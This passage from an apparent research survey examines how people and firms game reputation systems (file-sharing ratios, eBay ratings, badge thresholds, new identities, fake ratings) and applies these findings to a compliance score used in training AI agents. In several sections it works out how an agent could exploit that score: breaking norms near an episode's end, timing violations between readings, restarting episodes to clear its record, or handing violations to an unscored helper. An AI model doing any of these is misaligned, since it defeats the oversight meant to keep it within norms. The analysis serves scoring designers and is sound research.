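The best field evidence comes from file sharing. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, and someone who has the whole file can stay online and upload it to others, which is called seeding. Seeding does not directly benefit the uploader, so many private communities track each member's ratio of uploads to downloads and set a minimum.

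*Economics of BitTorrent Communities* (Kash, Lai and colleagues, 2011) studies DIME, a community of about 110,000 accounts that shares concert recordings. DIME asks members to upload at least a quarter as much as they download, so each gigabyte uploaded earns the right to download four. A snapshot of members' upload-to-download ratios shows a spike at 0.25, which suggests that a group of them uploaded only the minimum.

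Members could earn credit much more easily on some files than on others. In the hours after someone posted a recording, many members wanted it, so a seeder could upload a great deal. Within days, the upload rate had dropped sharply. Every gigabyte counted the same, however hard the file was to find. A member could therefore download a new file, earn credit by seeding it, and spend that credit on an old one.

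DIME's administrators inadvertently tested this when they let members download without using credit from 23 to 26 December 2010, while uploads still earned it. If members had been avoiding old files because those files earned them little credit, they should have downloaded more of them during those days. Downloads of files over a week old rose by 60–70%, and downloads of files over sixty days old nearly doubled, while downloads of new files showed no noticeable increase. The holiday may have given people more time to download, but that doesn't explain why only downloads of old files rose.

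Members may also have learned to do this with experience. The typical member who had joined within the past two weeks started a download 96 hours after the file appeared, while the typical member who had joined more than 50 days ago started after 11 hours. Kash and colleagues suggest that newcomers may not know how hard it is to earn credit on old files. But newcomers may also want recordings from before they joined, or have come for a single file and not plan to stay.

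Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User Behaviors in Private BitTorrent Communities*, found hoarding on a larger scale. They collected data from three communities that required a ratio of 0.7. In the one they describe most closely, about 18% of members had ratios above 5. Someone with a ratio of 5 could download six times as much again without uploading more, and still meet the requirement. Jia and colleagues, who did not ask members for their reasons, suggest that these members may be saving for future downloads, but also that they may be generous or enjoy the status.

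A high ratio was also a poor guide to effort. Many members seeded for very long periods but uploaded little, because about 80% of the active files had nobody downloading them. Other members, whom Jia and colleagues call gamers, spent less time seeding than downloading. Their ratios were lower, though generally high enough to stay in the community, and they uploaded up to ten times faster than the rest. Jia and colleagues think the gamers reached these speeds partly by joining new files early, though fast connections would help too.

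Saved credit can also undermine the purpose of the rule. In *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities*, Jia, Rahman and colleagues use a theoretical model to show that a community can stop functioning when its members hold too much credit. This is likely because, as Kash and colleagues mention, people who feel rich are less willing to work for more credit.

The file-sharing evidence supports only part of the analogy. It suggests that people earn a score where earning is easy, save more of it than they currently need, and spend it where earning is hard. It can't show that they would spend it on breaking a rule, because the credit is meant to be spent on downloads.

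### When only recent conduct counts

*Limited Records and Reputation*, by Liu and Skrzypacz, models a seller who stays in the market and deals with a succession of buyers, each of whom sees only what the seller did in the last K periods. In economic models where buyers can see the full history, one act of cheating can expose an opportunist for good, but here buyers can no longer see it after K periods.

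Suppose buyers see a seller's last ten deals. A seller who cheats once and is then honest ten times has a clean record again. It can therefore cheat every eleventh buyer, each of whom will see ten honest deals.

The theory also explains why buyers deal with a seller they know to be an opportunist. A buyer who can see that the seller cheated eight deals ago also knows that the seller is close to a clean record and would be foolish to cheat just before that record becomes most valuable. The buyer can therefore trust the seller for now. Trust grows as the offence gets older, until a buyer arrives who can no longer see it. The seller cheats that buyer, exploiting the trust that earlier buyers helped to build. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble.

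Every player in this model is rational and reads the record correctly. The cycle of building and exploiting a reputation follows from the length of the record alone, whereas the con-man's cycle is scripted. This makes the theory more relevant to a learning agent, which would also have to arrive at the cycle by pursuing its own reward. But the theory describes how fully rational players would behave in equilibrium, and an agent in training may learn to behave differently.

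### What a cap on the score changes

Under the beta formula, a seller can save up enough good ratings to cover a run of violations. With 98 good ratings and no bad ones, it could cheat 23 times in a row and still score above 0.8. HAVA rules this out only because it both caps the score at 1 and drops it to 0 after a serious violation.

Trust in the Yu and Singh model can't exceed 1 either, but cheating barely lowers it when it is close to 1. With β = −0.2, one act of cheating lowers trust from 0.99 to 0.9875.

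Under HAVA, an agent can still misbehave first and make up for it afterwards, like the delivery robot that jumps a queue early and repairs its score before the delivery. If the robot made one delivery every 60 steps, it could do this in every round, and its score at each delivery would be the same as that of a robot that had never jumped a queue. By contrast, a buyer who sees a beta score of 0.8 at least learns that the seller cheats about one time in five.

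## Placing violations where the score reacts late or no longer matters

The delivery robot gains by jumping a queue early because its score has time to recover. An agent can also gain without that recovery if it commits its violations before the score reacts, at the end of an episode, or between two checks.

### Cheating faster than the news spreads

Suppose an online seller with a good rating takes payment for 500 orders in a week and ships nothing. The buyers wait for their parcels before they complain, so the rating stays high until the seller has the money. This is a reputation lag attack, which Kerr and Cohen were the first to identify. Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, define it as an attack in which the attacker gets away with more than it would if everyone learned of each act at once. They knew of no well-reported real case, but suspected that people had mistaken such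 attacks for more obvious ones, such as fake ratings.

In Sirur and Muller's model, users tell one another what they know about an attacker. Each user weighs the good acts they have heard of against the bad ones, and refuses to deal with the attacker if the balance is too poor. Sirur and Muller prove that the attacker does best by performing all its good acts first, then waiting, and then cheating.

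The proof works by swapping neighbouring actions. Moving a good act earlier gives news of it more time to spread, and moving a bad act later gives news of it less time, so neither change can worsen anyone's opinion of the attacker. Repeating these swaps until none are left puts good acts first, then waiting, then cheating.

The proof requires every act to count equally, however old it is. Sirur and Muller suggest giving old acts less weight as a simple defence, since the attacker then loses credit while it waits. But this also erases old violations, which lets the seller in Liu and Skrzypacz's model cheat repeatedly.

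Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, measured the effect in simulations with 400 users. On average, each connected pair shared everything they knew about the attacker once per unit of time. A user refused to deal with the attacker after learning of five more cheats than good deals. If news spread instantly, an attacker that only cheated could do so five times. With lag, it could in principle cheat every user five times, or 2,000 times in total.

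The number of cheats depended mostly on the attacker's speed. Slow attackers did about as well as they would have without lag, and the fastest came close to 2,000 cheats. The number rose most steeply when the attacker acted around 4,000 times per unit of time, which is about how often all the users together communicated.

Good deals helped the attacker little when it scattered them among its cheats. At the highest speed, 64 good deals allowed about 64 more cheats, the same as without lag. Good deals help far more in the best order, because each one that everyone has heard of lets the attacker cheat each of the 400 users once more. With 64 good deals, the maximum number of cheats rises from 2,000 to 27,600. Fast attackers came close to this maximum after waiting about one unit of time, roughly as long as news of a deal took to reach everyone.

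Sirur and Muller describe the attack as an exit strategy because nobody will deal with the attacker by the end. It suits someone who doesn't need the reputation afterwards.

### Why a hard planning problem protects little

An attacker could do better still by choosing its victims well, since some users spread news faster than others. But this can be very hard to plan. Sirur and Muller outline a proof that deciding whether the attacker can cheat a given number of times without any good deals is NP-hard, even if it knows in advance who will talk to whom and when. No known method solves every NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows.

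This is weak protection, because the result concerns finding an exact answer in the hardest cases, and an attacker needs only a plan that yields a gain. In the simulations, fast attackers that picked their victims at random came close to the maximum. Avoiding well-connected users helped slower attackers slightly, but hardly at all in networks where everyone had a similar number of connections.

Sirur and Muller also warn that their simulations may not carry over to centralised systems such as eBay. A compliance score in training is even more centralised. A single program monitors the agent, so the agent can't choose between victims or exploit the time gossip takes to spread. But it still matters how many times the agent can act before the score changes.

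### What a late score is worth to an agent

HAVA updates the score after every action, so the score has no lag. A designer would introduce a lag by relying on a slower check, such as a person who reads the agent's logs.

Suppose the earlier agent, which earns 1 per step at α = 0.1, gets an extra 10 on each step where it commits a serious violation. HAVA normally cancels this gain. If the score reacts 20 steps late, though, the agent can commit 20 violations at full weight and collect an extra 200. The score then stays at 0 for 20 steps and takes another 45 to recover, and the agent loses 56 in reward over that time. It still gains 144 overall and can repeat the process.

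The delay also removes information from the policy's input. After 20 violations, the score in the input would still be 1, and the loss of reward would begin only once the agent was complying again. The agent might be slow to learn that the violations caused the loss, and so break norms even when doing so doesn't increase its total reward.

### What eBay sellers did before they left

A score deters violations only if the agent still has something to earn with it. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied what sellers do shortly before they stop selling. Between October 2002 and March 2003, they collected the feedback histories of 819 eBay sellers who dealt in two kinds of collectible coins, a laptop model or a Beanie Baby toy. When they checked in January 2004 who was still in business, 152 sellers had made no transaction in the past 45 days, and eBay no longer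 recognised the accounts of another 104.

Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at sellers who had left eBay but whose records they could still read, and compared each seller's last 25 sales with the whole history. They counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users treat the two much alike. On average, 4.38% of the last 25 ratings were negative, against 1.61% over the sellers' entire histories, or about 1.1 per 25 sales instead of 0.4. In one extreme case, a seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ones in her last 25 sales, or 44%.

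The increase fits the idea that sellers use up a reputation they no longer need, but other explanations fit too. A failing business may ship late and then close, and bad ratings may drive a seller out. The average may also understate the increase, because it leaves out the accounts that had vanished, which may have included some of the worst offenders.

Sellers also seem to take less care after their first negative rating. Among sellers with more than two negative ratings, the first came after about 241 sales and the second after another 189. The article published in 2010 reports that weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8% after the first negative rating, and that later ones had much less impact.

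Cabral and Hortaçsu checked whether buyers rather than sellers had changed. Buyers who left the first negative rating were generally no more critical than those who left later ones, and sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first negative rating than against later ones. A student who compared pairs of comments judged the second one nastier in 51% of cases, which is close to chance. Cabral and Hortaçsu concluded that the sellers' conduct had changed.

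### Why a reputation loses its hold

They explain this with a model of a seller who stays in the market for a fixed number of periods. Good sellers nearly always satisfy the buyer. Bad sellers do so more often if they make a costly effort. As long as a bad seller's record is perfect, buyers may take it for a good one, so the effort is worthwhile. After one negative rating, buyers are almost sure the seller is bad, and it stops making the effort.

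This outcome occurs only if buyers start out fairly confident in the seller and the seller's discount factor is neither very low nor very close to 1. A bad seller never makes an effort if the discount factor is too low, and the model allows many different outcomes if it is too close to 1.

In Bengt Holmström's theory of career concerns, the incentive can fade without any bad rating. A manager works hard because employers take good results as evidence of ability. As results accumulate, employers become surer of that ability, so each new result changes their opinion less and the manager gains less from the effort. Close to retirement, the manager has little left to gain from their opinion. A beta reputation score similarly gives a seller with a long record less incentive to behave well, because each new rating changes the score less.

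Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied sellers whose buyers see only noisy signs of their conduct. An opportunistic seller with an excellent reputation can cheat occasionally, because buyers blame a bad result on bad luck. But the bad results add up as evidence, so in the long run buyers work out what kind of seller they face and the seller loses the false reputation.

These theories concern what people believe about someone, whereas HAVA's score follows a fixed formula that gives a long record no extra protection. The score therefore continues to deter violations as the record grows, but deters them less as the episode nears its end.

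### The last steps of an episode

Even on the final step, HAVA cancels a bonus earned by a serious violation, but not the gain from avoiding a penalty. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at α = 0.1 and reaches a point where keeping a norm would cost it a penalty of 20 for lateness. If it breaks the norm seriously instead, it avoids the penalty and earns nothing on that step. That leaves it 20 better off, minus the reward it loses during the rest of the episode while its score recovers. Without discounting, the result depends on how many steps remain:

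| Steps left after the violation | Later reward lost | Net gain from the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 45 or more | 36.0 | −16.0 |
| 30 | 28.4 | −8.4 |
| 20 | 19.6 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | +10.1 |
| 0 | 0 | +20.0 |

An agent that maximises its reward would follow the norm for most of the episode and break it once 20 or fewer steps remained. On the final step, the score no longer deters violations. The agent has to recognise that the episode is about to end, but this is often easy. For example, an agent driving a car can detect when it has almost crossed the junction.

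The first violation also makes a second one more tempting. At a score near 0, HAVA nearly doubles penalties, under the rule that stops violators from escaping them. If the agent faced the same choice on the next step, keeping the norm would bring a penalty of almost 40, and breaking it would again bring none on that step.

A low discount factor has much the same effect as being near the end of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a violation with plenty of steps left reduces discounted later reward by about 30, so the agent does better to accept the penalty of 20 than to break the norm. At γ = 0.9, the reduction is only about 9, and the agent gains by breaking the norm at any point in the episode.

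The pattern changes if most of the reward comes at the end. A violation would lose the delivery robot the most reward just before it delivers the parcel and none afterwards, so it would behave best on the way there and worst on the way home.

All these figures follow from HAVA's formulas rather than from observing a trained agent. An experimenter could look for the effect by plotting violations against the number of steps left in the episode, then lengthening the episode to see whether the violations move with its end.

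### Just good enough for the badge

eBay also gives its better sellers a badge, which it awards at fixed intervals. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, studied what happened in September 2009, when eBay replaced one badge with another that was harder to earn. The share of sellers with a badge fell from around 10% to about 4%. The new badge brought a 20% discount on eBay's commission and a better place in search results, so it was worth some effort to win back.

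They measured quality by dividing the number of positive ratings by all transactions, so transactions that buyers didn't rate counted against the seller. They then compared about 400 product categories, some of which had many more sellers who had lost the badge than others. Over the first six months, the only group of established sellers that clearly improved was those who had lost the badge and regained it within three months. Those who lost it and didn't soon regain it showed no clear improvement until the second half of the year.

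This suggests that some sellers raised their quality because the threshold moved. But the comparison is partly circular, because sellers who regain a badge are likely to be those who improved, whatever their reason. Sellers who kept the badge throughout also improved in the second half of the year, although they had already met the new standard.

In February 2016, eBay stopped counting most buyer complaints towards the badge and relied mainly on what sellers did themselves, such as cancelling orders or shipping late. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that after eBay announced the change, sellers who were then just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it.

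Their explanation is that a clearer threshold makes it easier to do just enough to meet it. A careful seller needs a safety margin when a badge depends on buyers' moods, but can aim precisely when it depends on the seller's own actions. The clearer rule also encourages some sellers who would otherwise have given up, so it could raise or lower effort overall. An automated compliance score is about as clear as a rule can be, so a designer who attached a threshold to one should expect agents to settle just above it.

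The length of the assessment window may also matter. eBay judges sellers with at least 400 transactions in the past three months on those months alone, and other sellers on the past twelve. Larger sellers improved more after the change. Hui, Jin and Liu suggest that the shorter window let these sellers benefit sooner, but also that they had more sales over which to profit from the badge and spread the cost of improving.

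Sellers did not visibly neglect what eBay had stopped counting, as the shares of items that never arrived or didn't match their description showed no systematic change. Sellers may have kept up their standards because buyers could still leave bad feedback and unresolved complaints still counted against the badge, rather than because they had internalised a norm.

### A score read at intervals

The badge studies measure how much effort sellers make near a threshold, but not when they make it. Sellers have a reason to time their effort, because eBay assesses them on the 20th of each month. A seller who passes can treat buyers badly from the 21st and keep the badge for about four weeks, which may be long enough for a seller who plans to leave.

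A seller that plans to stay has less room to game the score, because eBay counts every defect in the window, however early it occurred. But the seller can still use up its allowance. The 2016 rules permit defects in 0.5% of transactions, so a seller with 1,000 sales in the window can cancel five of them and keep the badge. It might choose the five items whose prices have risen most since the buyers paid.

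A compliance score that recovers is easier to exploit if the training program reads it only at intervals. Suppose the program updates HAVA's score after every step at α = 0.1, but reads it every 60 steps and uses that reading to weight the next 60 rewards. The agent can break the norm on each of the first 15 steps after a reading and comply for the next 45, which brings the score back to 1 by the next reading. It would violate the norm on a quarter of steps without losing any reward.

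## Shedding a bad record by changing identity

An agent with a low score loses reward while it waits for the score to recover. If it can return under a new identity instead, it may avoid most of that loss. Whitewashing of this kind pays when:

value of a fresh start − cost of entry > value of the old identity

Each value is the total future reward the agent can expect. For the old identity, this assumes that the agent either repairs its record or carries on with a bad score, whichever gives the higher expected reward.

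Suppose complaints have cut an online seller's profit from $1,000 a month to $400, and winning the customers back would take six months of careful service. With a new account, the seller would earn $700 a month for six months and $1,000 after that. The new account is worth $1,800 more than the old one, so the seller gains by switching if opening it costs less than that.

Whether changing identity helps depends largely on the score a newcomer receives. Under the beta reputation formula, that score is 0.5. A seller with two good ratings and eight bad ones scores 0.25 and would need six honest sales to get back to 0.5, but could get there immediately by opening a new account. A seller with eight good ratings and two bad ones scores 0.75, so switching would lower its score. In the grid example of Varys and colleagues, the agent starts with a score of 1, the highest possible, so a new identity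 improves on any damaged record.

Whitewashing also weakens a score as a deterrent, because a bad record can't hurt an agent more than replacing it would. In AER, the trust model by Salehi-Abari and White, each act of cheating takes more cooperation to repair than the last. But suppose strangers start with a trust of 0 and the con-man cheats whenever its trust reaches 0.8. With the starting parameters used earlier, a newcomer reaches 0.8 after 16 cooperations. The con-man can cheat, repair the damage with 4 cooperations, cheat again, repair that with 8, cheat a third time and return under a new name. It can repeat this cycle forever, cooperating 28 times for every three acts of cheating.

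### Why honest newcomers pay

The obvious defence is to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again, but this also hurts newcomers who have done nothing wrong. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) asked whether a community could avoid this defence.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction t of the players. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, but not who is using it.

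If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so players don't gain by cheating. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Suppose 10% of players leave each round. An established player who cheats another established player gains 1 immediately and has a 90% chance of remaining for the next round. If established players cheat newcomers with probability q, a player who returns as a newcomer loses 1.9q on average, mostly because it is likely to be cheated. Cheating stops being profitable when 0.9 × 1.9q reaches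 1, so q has to be about 0.58.

In a large community where mistakes are rare, the dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction t / (2 − t), where t is the fraction of players who leave each round. The loss is about 5% when 10% of players leave each round and 0.5% when 1% do. It is small when players stay a long time, because the dues apply to each player only once.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does appreciably better under these conditions. Established players must expect to earn more than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer earnings from newcomers to established players. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals wastes more, because newcomers miss out on larger deals and nobody else gets what they lose.

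The community could spare newcomers whenever nobody misbehaved in the previous round, but this rarely helps in a large population, where someone misbehaves almost every round.

Real communities put newcomers at a disadvantage in various ways. On an online market for cards from the game Magic, a trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the established trader would send theirs in return. Distrust can also discourage honest newcomers. In a support group for parents of premature babies, a girl who said she was 15 deceived about 400 members for months. The group then began checking that members really had premature babies, and some newcomers disliked the suspicion.

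### What a new name has to cost

A community can also charge for names directly. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a whitewasher who faces players using tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates with strangers and afterwards copies the other player's last move. The whitewasher always cheats and changes its name after every round. It does worse than an honest player if

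cost of a new name > (T − R) / γ

where T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, and γ the discount factor. The gain from cheating, T − R, comes at once and the charge one round later. With their payoffs of 5 for T and 3 for R, and γ = 0.9, a new name has to cost more than 2.22.

Such a charge may stop planned cheating without stopping name changes. A player who has cheated by mistake can repair the record by cooperating for one round while the other player retaliates, but earns 0 in that round. Under a new name, the same cooperation would earn 3. At a charge of 2.5, a player therefore still gains by changing names after a mistake, though not by cheating on purpose.

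The same charge also affects people differently. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If 10% of players leave each round, the charge must exceed about 111 to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 before leaving.

Friedman and Resnick prefer names that are free but can't be replaced. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, so the person remains anonymous. People may still use replaceable names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does. The main weakness is that someone could obtain extra pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities.

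### Strangers on file-sharing networks

Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers serve one another directly, made whitewashing a practical problem. Many of these networks had no central authority to check identities, and many users used others' resources without contributing their own. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* cites measurements showing that about 70% of users on the file-sharing network Gnutella shared no files in 2000, and 85% in 2005.

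*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models users who differ in generosity. A user contributes if their generosity exceeds the current load on each contributor, which is 1 divided by the share of users who contribute. When fewer people contribute, this load rises, so others may stop too.

Suppose users' generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 3. If everyone contributes, the burden on each contributor is 1, and the third of users whose generosity is below 1 stop contributing. The burden rises to 1.5, which leaves half of the users contributing. It then rises to 2, which leaves a third, and then to 3, at which point nobody contributes. If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 5 instead, the network settles with about 72% of users contributing.

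When generosity is low, the network can survive by giving free-riders worse service. But a free-rider with a new name looks like a newcomer, so when names are free the network has to penalise all newcomers. *A Survey of Incentive Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Rahman, 2009) reports that the model shows this penalty discourages whitewashers effectively, and adds to the burden on the community only in limited cases where turnover is high. This agrees with Friedman and Resnick, whose dues also burden the community most when many people come and go.

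A fixed penalty can still be too harsh or too lenient. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated users who could switch to whichever strategy seemed to earn more. One strategy was to take services, give none and change names after every transaction. When the cooperative users helped every stranger, cooperation collapsed. Refusing every stranger worked if users shared their records of one another. If they relied only on their own experience, cooperative users refused each other at the first meeting and never began to cooperate.

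The most successful policy treated each stranger according to how recent strangers had behaved. If they had provided three services for every ten they consumed, a user helped the next stranger with probability 0.3. When users shared records and fewer than about 10% of them left after each transaction, this worked as well as refusing all strangers. It also allowed cooperation to start when users had only their own records.

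The adaptive policy avoids penalizing honest newcomers while whitewashers are rare, but during a wave of whitewashing it still penalizes them for what others did.

### Firms that change their names

There is field evidence that bad records lead firms to change their names. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2011) found that a residential plumbing firm with complaints one standard deviation above average was 133.2% more likely to change its name.

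Firms with longer track records were less likely to change their names or close, as the condition for whitewashing predicts if an older name has more customers attached to it. Firms that had invested more in their business, for instance through advertising, tended to change their names rather than close.

The link between complaints and new names doesn't prove that every firm that changed its name was hiding a bad record. A struggling firm may also change its name because it has a new owner or is changing its line of work. But changing names takes far more work for a plumbing firm than for an online seller, so the temptation to hide a bad record this way should be stronger online.

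### Buying an established name

Someone with a bad record can also skip the newcomer stage by buying an account with a good record. HKUST (2018) describes how people sell online accounts by handing over the username and password, sometimes for thousands of dollars. It does not measure how common these sales are or how buyers behave afterwards.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, explains why a market for firms' names can exist. In this model, a firm's name is its only asset, and customers can't see when the firm changes hands. The market for names is then always active, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. Some customers will therefore trust a firm because of a record that a better firm earned.

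In several model economies where buyers had imperfect information, Filipovich (2000) found that trade in names did not improve what customers received and could make it worse. The chance to sell an account may still lead a seller who is about to retire to behave better, since that seller otherwise has little reason to protect a reputation. In the model in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, which would reward good conduct up to the end.

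Treating newcomers badly makes established accounts more valuable. If a newcomer makes $1,800 less profit than an established seller, a whitewasher should be willing to pay up to $1,800 more for an account with a good record than for a new one. The newcomer penalty therefore deters whitewashing only if accounts are hard to transfer or expensive to buy.

### A new episode as a new identity

For a trained agent, the closest equivalent to a new account is a new episode. Varys and colleagues don't say what happens to the score between episodes, but it starts at 1 in their grid example, which suggests that it resets. The consequences below are inferred from how scoring and training work and have not been observed in a trained agent.

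In ordinary episodic training, the agent maximises the reward within each episode separately, so it has no reason to end an episode early just to start the next one with a clean score.

Carrying the score over to the next episode would not by itself remove the incentive to misbehave near the end of the current one. A late violation would make the next episode start with a low score, but an agent that maximises only the current episode's reward would ignore that. The designer would also have to make the agent maximise reward across episodes, for example by treating the whole run as one long task.

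If later rewards count but the score still resets, an agent that can trigger a restart can truly whitewash its record. The agent that earns 1 per step at α = 0.1 loses about 36 in reward while its score recovers from a serious violation. If it can restart instead, and restarting takes ten steps without reward, it loses only 10. It could also commit several violations in a row before restarting, losing only that step's reward for each extra one.

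A designer could copy the newcomer penalty by starting every episode at a score of 0. An agent that always complied would then lose about 36 in reward per episode, or 16% if an episode has 220 steps that each earn 1. The agent would also have less reason to follow norms at the start, when each violation would reduce its reward by only about 1.

The penalty is unnecessary in training because the training program can keep one score for the agent across all its episodes. On the internet, keeping one score for each person would require an intermediary.

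### Handing the violation to someone else

An agent may also avoid a bad record by getting an unscored agent or tool to break the norm. Suppose the delivery robot asks a second robot, which has no score, to jump the queue and bring back the extra parcel. The first robot only makes a request and accepts a parcel. If the norms permit both, its score stays at 1 and it receives the full reward for the delivery.

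This route is also an inference. It is more attractive than whitewashing because the agent has no bad record to replace. It requires that the agent can make such requests and that its reward includes what the helper achieves. The agent could then discover the arrangement by trial and error, without representing it as a way around the score.

A designer could count the helper's violations against the agent that gave the order, but the program would have to trace which agent gave each order. Giving the helper its own score may not be enough. In a system that rates tools as well as agents, like that of Chard and colleagues, a violation could lower the tool's score, and the agent could then switch to another tool.

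### New versions and new accounts

After training, the people who run an agent usually control its identity. A company whose shopping agent has poor ratings could register it under a new account, as a seller can. The agent would not have to plan the change or have any information about it.

Updating the underlying model creates a less obvious problem. If the new version keeps the old account and score, users rely on a record earned by a different policy, much as customers do when a firm changes owners without their knowledge. But if every version starts with a new account and score, a company can shed a bad record by releasing a version with trivial changes.

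Carrying over only the bad ratings would remove that temptation, but it would also penalise a company that had fixed the fault, which would give companies less reason to fix faults. The operator of the rating system could partly avoid this by testing each new version before deciding how much of the old record to keep, provided the tests measure the conduct that earned the bad ratings.

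## Manufacturing a good record

A seller who opens a new account loses the bad ratings but has no good ones yet, and may want to fake some. Faking ratings is also a form of laundering. An agent in training usually has no raters to bribe or threaten, but it can exploit any mistakes made by the program that judges its conduct.

### Ratings for a penny

*Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a market for ratings that Jennifer Brown and John Morgan found on eBay. Between June and December 2005, 526 sellers posted 6,526 listings for cheap or apparently worthless items, and 5,127 of these sold. More than 80% of the listings had a fixed price of one penny. eBay charged 30 cents for such a listing, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale. In return, the seller and buyer could each gain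 a positive rating from the other.

One seller posted 304 of these offers in June 2005 and lost $87.64 on them. Once his feedback score reached 598, he began selling undeveloped land, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. All his earlier feedback had been positive, but he received no positive feedback for the land. The press release doesn't say whether the buyers got their land, or how many of the other 525 sellers went on to cheat. Some may have wanted only the higher prices that a good rating brings.

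Under the beta reputation formula, a seller with 300 good ratings from penny sales could cheat 14 buyers in a row and still score above 0.95. Giving larger sales more weight would help. In Kerr's Trunits system, each honest sale adds 20% of its price to the value a seller can cover, so 300 penny sales would add only 60 cents.

### How much false ratings can hide

Sellers can also bribe buyers to praise them. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) call this ballot-stuffing in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* and study how much information dishonest raters of any kind can destroy.

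Suppose each rating is either good or bad, and only 30% of raters are honest. If the others always lied, 70% of ratings would be false, and a buyer could believe the opposite of each one. The liars do more harm by telling the truth about 29% of the time, because half of all ratings are then true and a rating is no more informative than a coin toss. If most raters are honest, the liars can't bring the share of true ratings down to half, so ratings always carry some information.

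A buyer who finds out afterwards whether each rating was true is much harder to fool, because one lie is enough to identify a dishonest rater. Over ten ratings from the same rater, liars can make the ratings worthless only if at most about one rater in 1,000 is honest. Wang and colleagues also found that raters who start out honest and then lie, a tactic researchers had often studied, are far from the most harmful.

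These results measure lost information, not lost money, and they assume that the buyer knows nothing about what each rating describes. A buyer may lose a lot of money by believing one false rating of an expensive item.

### Punishing complaints

A seller can also improve a record by discouraging bad ratings. On eBay, sellers once did this by threatening to rate the buyer badly in return. *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* found, in eBay data from 1999, that feedback was almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated.

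Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for retaliation in 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007. In about 460,000 of these, both sides left feedback that they did not later withdraw. When the buyer's rating was positive, the seller left a neutral or negative one in fewer than one case in 1,000. When the buyer's rating was neutral or negative, the seller also left a neutral or negative one in 65% of cases.

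Timing is better evidence of retaliation than a pair of bad ratings alone, because a bad transaction may annoy both sides. When both ratings were bad, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases, usually soon after the buyer's. The correlation between the two ratings (1 means perfect agreement) was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

Retaliation also gave sellers something to bargain with, because eBay removed ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. The two sides later withdrew about 27% of the ratings when the seller had answered a negative rating with another, but only about 3% when the seller had left the negative rating first.

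The resulting records barely distinguished one user from another. Of the 742,829 users in the data who had received feedback, 67% had a 100% positive record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

### What happened when eBay ended retaliation

eBay asked Bolton and colleagues for advice, and they compared two remedies. One was to hide each side's rating until both had rated or the time for rating had run out. The other was to keep the open ratings and add a second rating that only buyers could give and sellers could not trace.

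Other markets already used hidden ratings. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, 18.7% of the ratings that buyers gave were neutral, negative or later withdrawn, compared with 1.4% on eBay in the United States, though the two countries differ in many other ways. RentACoder, a market for programming work, switched from open to hidden ratings in April 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating did not change significantly.

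Bolton and colleagues also tested both remedies in a laboratory market with 192 students. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver. Under the old rules, the market achieved 47% of the gains that trade could have produced. The extra rating by buyers raised this share by 27%. Hidden ratings raised it by 16%, which could have been chance, and made buyers less likely to leave feedback.

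eBay introduced the extra rating in spring 2007. Buyers could now give a seller one to five stars for each of four aspects of a sale, and eBay published only the averages. The old ratings hardly changed, presumably because sellers could still retaliate against those. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers neutral or negative ratings.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the star ratings to measure how this second change affected sellers' conduct. The star system stayed the same and buyers had never had to fear retaliation for using it, so a rise in stars should mean sellers were treating buyers better. The average across about 5,200 sellers rose by 0.06 from 4.71, which is small on a five-point scale but nearly a third of the standard deviation between sellers. Sellers with below-median ratings improved by 0.09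 and the rest by 0.03, though low scores tend to drift back towards the average even without a change of rules.

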